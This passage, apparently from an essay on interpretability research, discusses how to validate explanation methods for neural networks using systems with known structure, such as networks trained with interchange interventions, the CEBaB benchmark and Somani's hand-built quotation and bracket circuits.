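These tests are easier to judge when researchers try them on a system they already know how to explain. Jonas and Kording used the microprocessor for this purpose. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using artificial networks instead, because they resemble brains more closely, can learn complex tasks, and let an experimenter observe and change everything. With complete access to a trained network, researchers can check whether a method's predictions come true, but they still lack an engineer's account of how the network works to compare with the method's explanation.

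Researchers can get closer to such an account by controlling what a network learns. Stanford AI Lab describes training that rewards a network for giving the right answers after interchange interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. The network that adds three numbers could be trained this way to store the sum of the first two in L3. A method that then failed to find the sum there would clearly be faulty. Networks that a proposed explanation cannot fit are equally useful. Wu and colleagues showed this by repeating the earlier team's interventions on such a network.

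Another approach is to compare explanation methods by how well they estimate a known effect. CEBaB is a benchmark for comparing explanations of how real-world concepts affect a model's output. Stanford AI Lab reports that, at the benchmark's release, existing methods generally did no better than simple baselines.

Built systems may be easier to take apart than trained ones. Somani's two tasks, closing quotations and choosing the type of bracket, require the same algorithm with different symbols. In the model he had altered for quotations, three connections were enough. When he tried to extract the bracket circuit from a model of the same size without building it in, he got exact answers only by keeping all 144 attention heads. A method that fails on a built system is unlikely to do better on a trained one, but a method that works on a built system may still fail on a trained one. Researchers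 could test this by creating a series of networks with progressively weaker pressure to adopt a known structure, and noting where each method begins to fail.
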